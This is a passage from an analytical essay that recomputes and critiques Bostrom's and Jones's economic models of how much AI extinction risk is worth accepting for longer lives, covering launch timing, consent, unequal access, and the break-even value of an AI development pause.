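The second and third columns are identical because the model gives everyone the same risk of death each year, whatever their age. Life expectancy is then 1 divided by that risk, so the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe equals the share of deaths that AI would avert. The figures of 97 and 33 per cent differ only because that share differs.

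Real death rates rise with age, which lowers the limit further for most treatments. Halving the death rate at every age would double life expectancy in Bostrom's model, but would add only about eight years with real death rates. For someone with 40 years left, this would justify a risk of 8/48, or 17 per cent, rather than the model's 50 per cent. By the same method, the limit is about 5 per cent for the slow-spread scenario and 10 per cent for fast spread. Only a treatment that stopped the risk of death from rising with age would bring the limit near 97 per cent.

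#### When to launch

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, so the choice becomes when to launch. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy when success brings 1,400 years of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 95% |
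|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The yearly falls in risk are relative, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 20 per cent to 18 per cent. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but a reader pointed out that Bostrom's formula gives 31.4.

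His model implies that people should wait until the risk falls to

a × m / (k + m),

where a is the avertable share, m is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), and k measures how fast safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is 0.105. With a 97 per cent avertable share, the threshold is 19 per cent, so a world starting at 20 per cent should wait eight months. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 6.4 per cent and the best wait would be almost 11 years.

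The model also assumes too many deaths during a short wait. Its risk of 2.5 per cent a year would mean over 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. People now alive have about 40 years left on average because most of them face a low risk now and a high one later. With a more realistic 0.8 per cent a year for the next decade, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent, even if success brings 1,400 years of life. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of eight months.

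Several of Bostrom's refinements change the recommended wait. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait rises from nothing to 29 years when the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to test, then slows as they solve the easier problems. This favours developing the system quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

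#### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones begins with AI's effect on income. In his model, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | Acceptable risk if AI also halves mortality |
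|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wealth soon stops adding much to well-being, so even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 or 2.6 per cent. Longer lives don't lose value in this way. In Jones's model, halving mortality cuts the yearly risk of death from 1 to 0.5 per cent and doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also applies a discount rate of 1 per cent, so the two rates together fall by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per cent. That drop accounts for most of the acceptable risk in the last column.

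In a simpler example without discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. But he too assumes that the risk of death doesn't rise with age. If halving mortality raised life expectancy from 80 to 88 instead of from 100 to 200, the same reasoning would justify a risk of only about 9 per cent.

### Whose lives and wishes count?

Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis includes only people alive today. If AI killed everyone, no later generations would live either, and many people care about that. Bostrom himself had earlier calculated, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that someone who values all possible future lives equally should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He added that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance speed against safety.

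*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* replies that only short-term consequences are predictable enough to guide policy, so speculative benefits in the far future can't justify serious harm to people alive now. This is a good argument against making detailed plans for the distant future, but it is weaker against avoiding extinction, because we can predict that extinction would leave no future generations.

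Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens the wait before launch. One reader of Bostrom's paper recoded the model and assumed that people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life.

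Valuing future generations doesn't always favour waiting, because they face dangers besides AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be rational for humanity if safer AI would take too long.

Häggström also objects that most people don't try to maximise their expected lifespan. Many would not accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit similarly notes in the discussion of the paper that people also want their children to be happy and the world to survive. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive, which he left for later work on extinction risk.

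Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of humanity. The best evidence suggests that people would not give it now. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Americans can't consent for everyone else, and some might answer differently if they thought waiting would cost their parents' lives. Bostrom replies that his calculations can inform a decision whoever makes it, just as a surgeon can explain the odds to a patient who then decides. But one patient's refusal doesn't affect anyone else's treatment, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused.

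### Who would get the longer lives?

Bostrom's simplest model gives everyone the 1,400 years, but critics in the discussion doubt that poor people would receive the treatment. Unequal access would lower the acceptable risk less than one might expect. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average remaining life would still be 176 years, and the acceptable risk would be 77 per cent. At one in a hundred, it would be 25 per cent. The averages stay high because one patient's extra 1,360 years count as much as the remaining lives of 34 untreated people.

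Few people would accept that trade if they were unlikely to be among the patients. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to each additional year of a very long life, which makes them more cautious. He also argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. For poor people this depends on how soon the treatment would reach them. If that took 20 years, many who were old at the launch would already have died.

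In both models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies also counts the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see the two as equally bad, and says this could justify more caution. One critic compared Bostrom's 97 per cent limit to killing 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom answered that his limit shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable all things considered. He added that people may have other reasons to reject deliberate killing, even if the numbers are the same.

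### Could narrower AI deliver the benefits during a pause?

A pause on the most dangerous systems does not have to stop medical research with other AI. A commenter on Piper's post *The costs of caution* argues that caution about large language models would not delay medical AI if the two use different technology, but concedes that a language model might itself automate medical research, in which case a pause would delay some of the benefit.

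If narrower AI makes medicine advance n times as fast as unaided researchers do, a year's pause delays medical progress by 1 − n/s years, instead of the 1 − 1/s years in the earlier formula.

| Scenario | Pace with advanced AI | Pace with narrower AI | Cost of a year's pause without narrower AI | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 2 | 1.5 | 4.9 million deaths | 2.5 million deaths |
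| Fast spread | 2 | 1.5 | 9.9 million deaths | 4.9 million deaths |
| Ageing treated | 10 | 3 | 32.8 million deaths | 25.5 million deaths |

The rates of progress with narrower AI are assumptions. A pause on training stronger models would leave existing ones in use, and researchers have not yet used these to their full potential. Narrower AI would help less if the main obstacle were a lack of scientific understanding that only a more capable system could provide.

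Better medicine during a pause would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom suggests that if people expected a treatment to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit. He thinks so large an improvement is unlikely to come quickly without superintelligence, since trials and worldwide distribution take time. A critic complained that he never estimates how likely such an improvement is, although it could change his conclusions more than most of the variables he models in detail. The complaint seems fair, and Bostrom's reply in the discussion gives reasons but no probability.

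### Would a pause lower the risk of killing everyone?

If AI killed everyone, about 8.3 billion people would die. Dividing the number of lives lost to a year's pause by 8.3 billion gives the reduction in this risk at which the pause would save as many lives as it lost.

| Scenario | Deaths from a year's pause | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 4.9 million | 0.06 percentage points |
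| Fast spread | 9.9 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| Ageing treated | 32.8 million | 0.40 percentage points |
| Every death counted | 60 million | 0.72 percentage points |

These figures ignore later generations. With either slow or fast spread, counting years of life instead of deaths would roughly halve the reduction needed, because the people killed in a catastrophe would have had about 40 years left on average, compared with 17 for the people the new treatments would save.

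Whether a pause could achieve such a reduction depends on the initial risk and on how much researchers learn during the pause. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If the risk were 5 per cent and a year of safety work reduced it by a tenth, it would fall by 0.5 percentage points, which would justify the pause in all three scenarios, but not if every death counted. If the work reduced the risk by only a hundredth, it would fall by 0.05 points, and the pause would cause more deaths than it prevented in all three scenarios.

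Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, want a much longer slowdown. They told Axios' *First look* (2026) that spreading development over about a decade would give society more time to solve the problems of superintelligence. A ten-year delay would lead to ten times as many deaths as a one-year delay, or about 49 million if AI would have spread slowly and 328 million if it would have led to a treatment for ageing. To offset those deaths, the slowdown would have to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. A 4-point reduction is plausible if the initial risk is 20 per cent, but impossible if it is 3 per cent.

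In the main example of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause is worth most at the start of a rapid rise in AI's abilities. Its value falls as the existing systems become more dangerous, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good. Moving computing power into safety research more than doubles the value of an early month. But according to the paper, a later pause could be worth more if stronger models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. The two recommendations differ mainly because of this assumption, which nobody has yet tested on the kind of system they describe.

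A badly designed pause could raise the risk instead. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful countries or secret military projects, and that computing power could build up and cause a sudden jump in AI abilities when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. In any of these cases, people would die waiting for treatments even though the delay made no one safer.

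Spending more on safety could lower the risk without a delay. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones finds that in most of the cases he models, this justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on making AI safer, even without counting future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.
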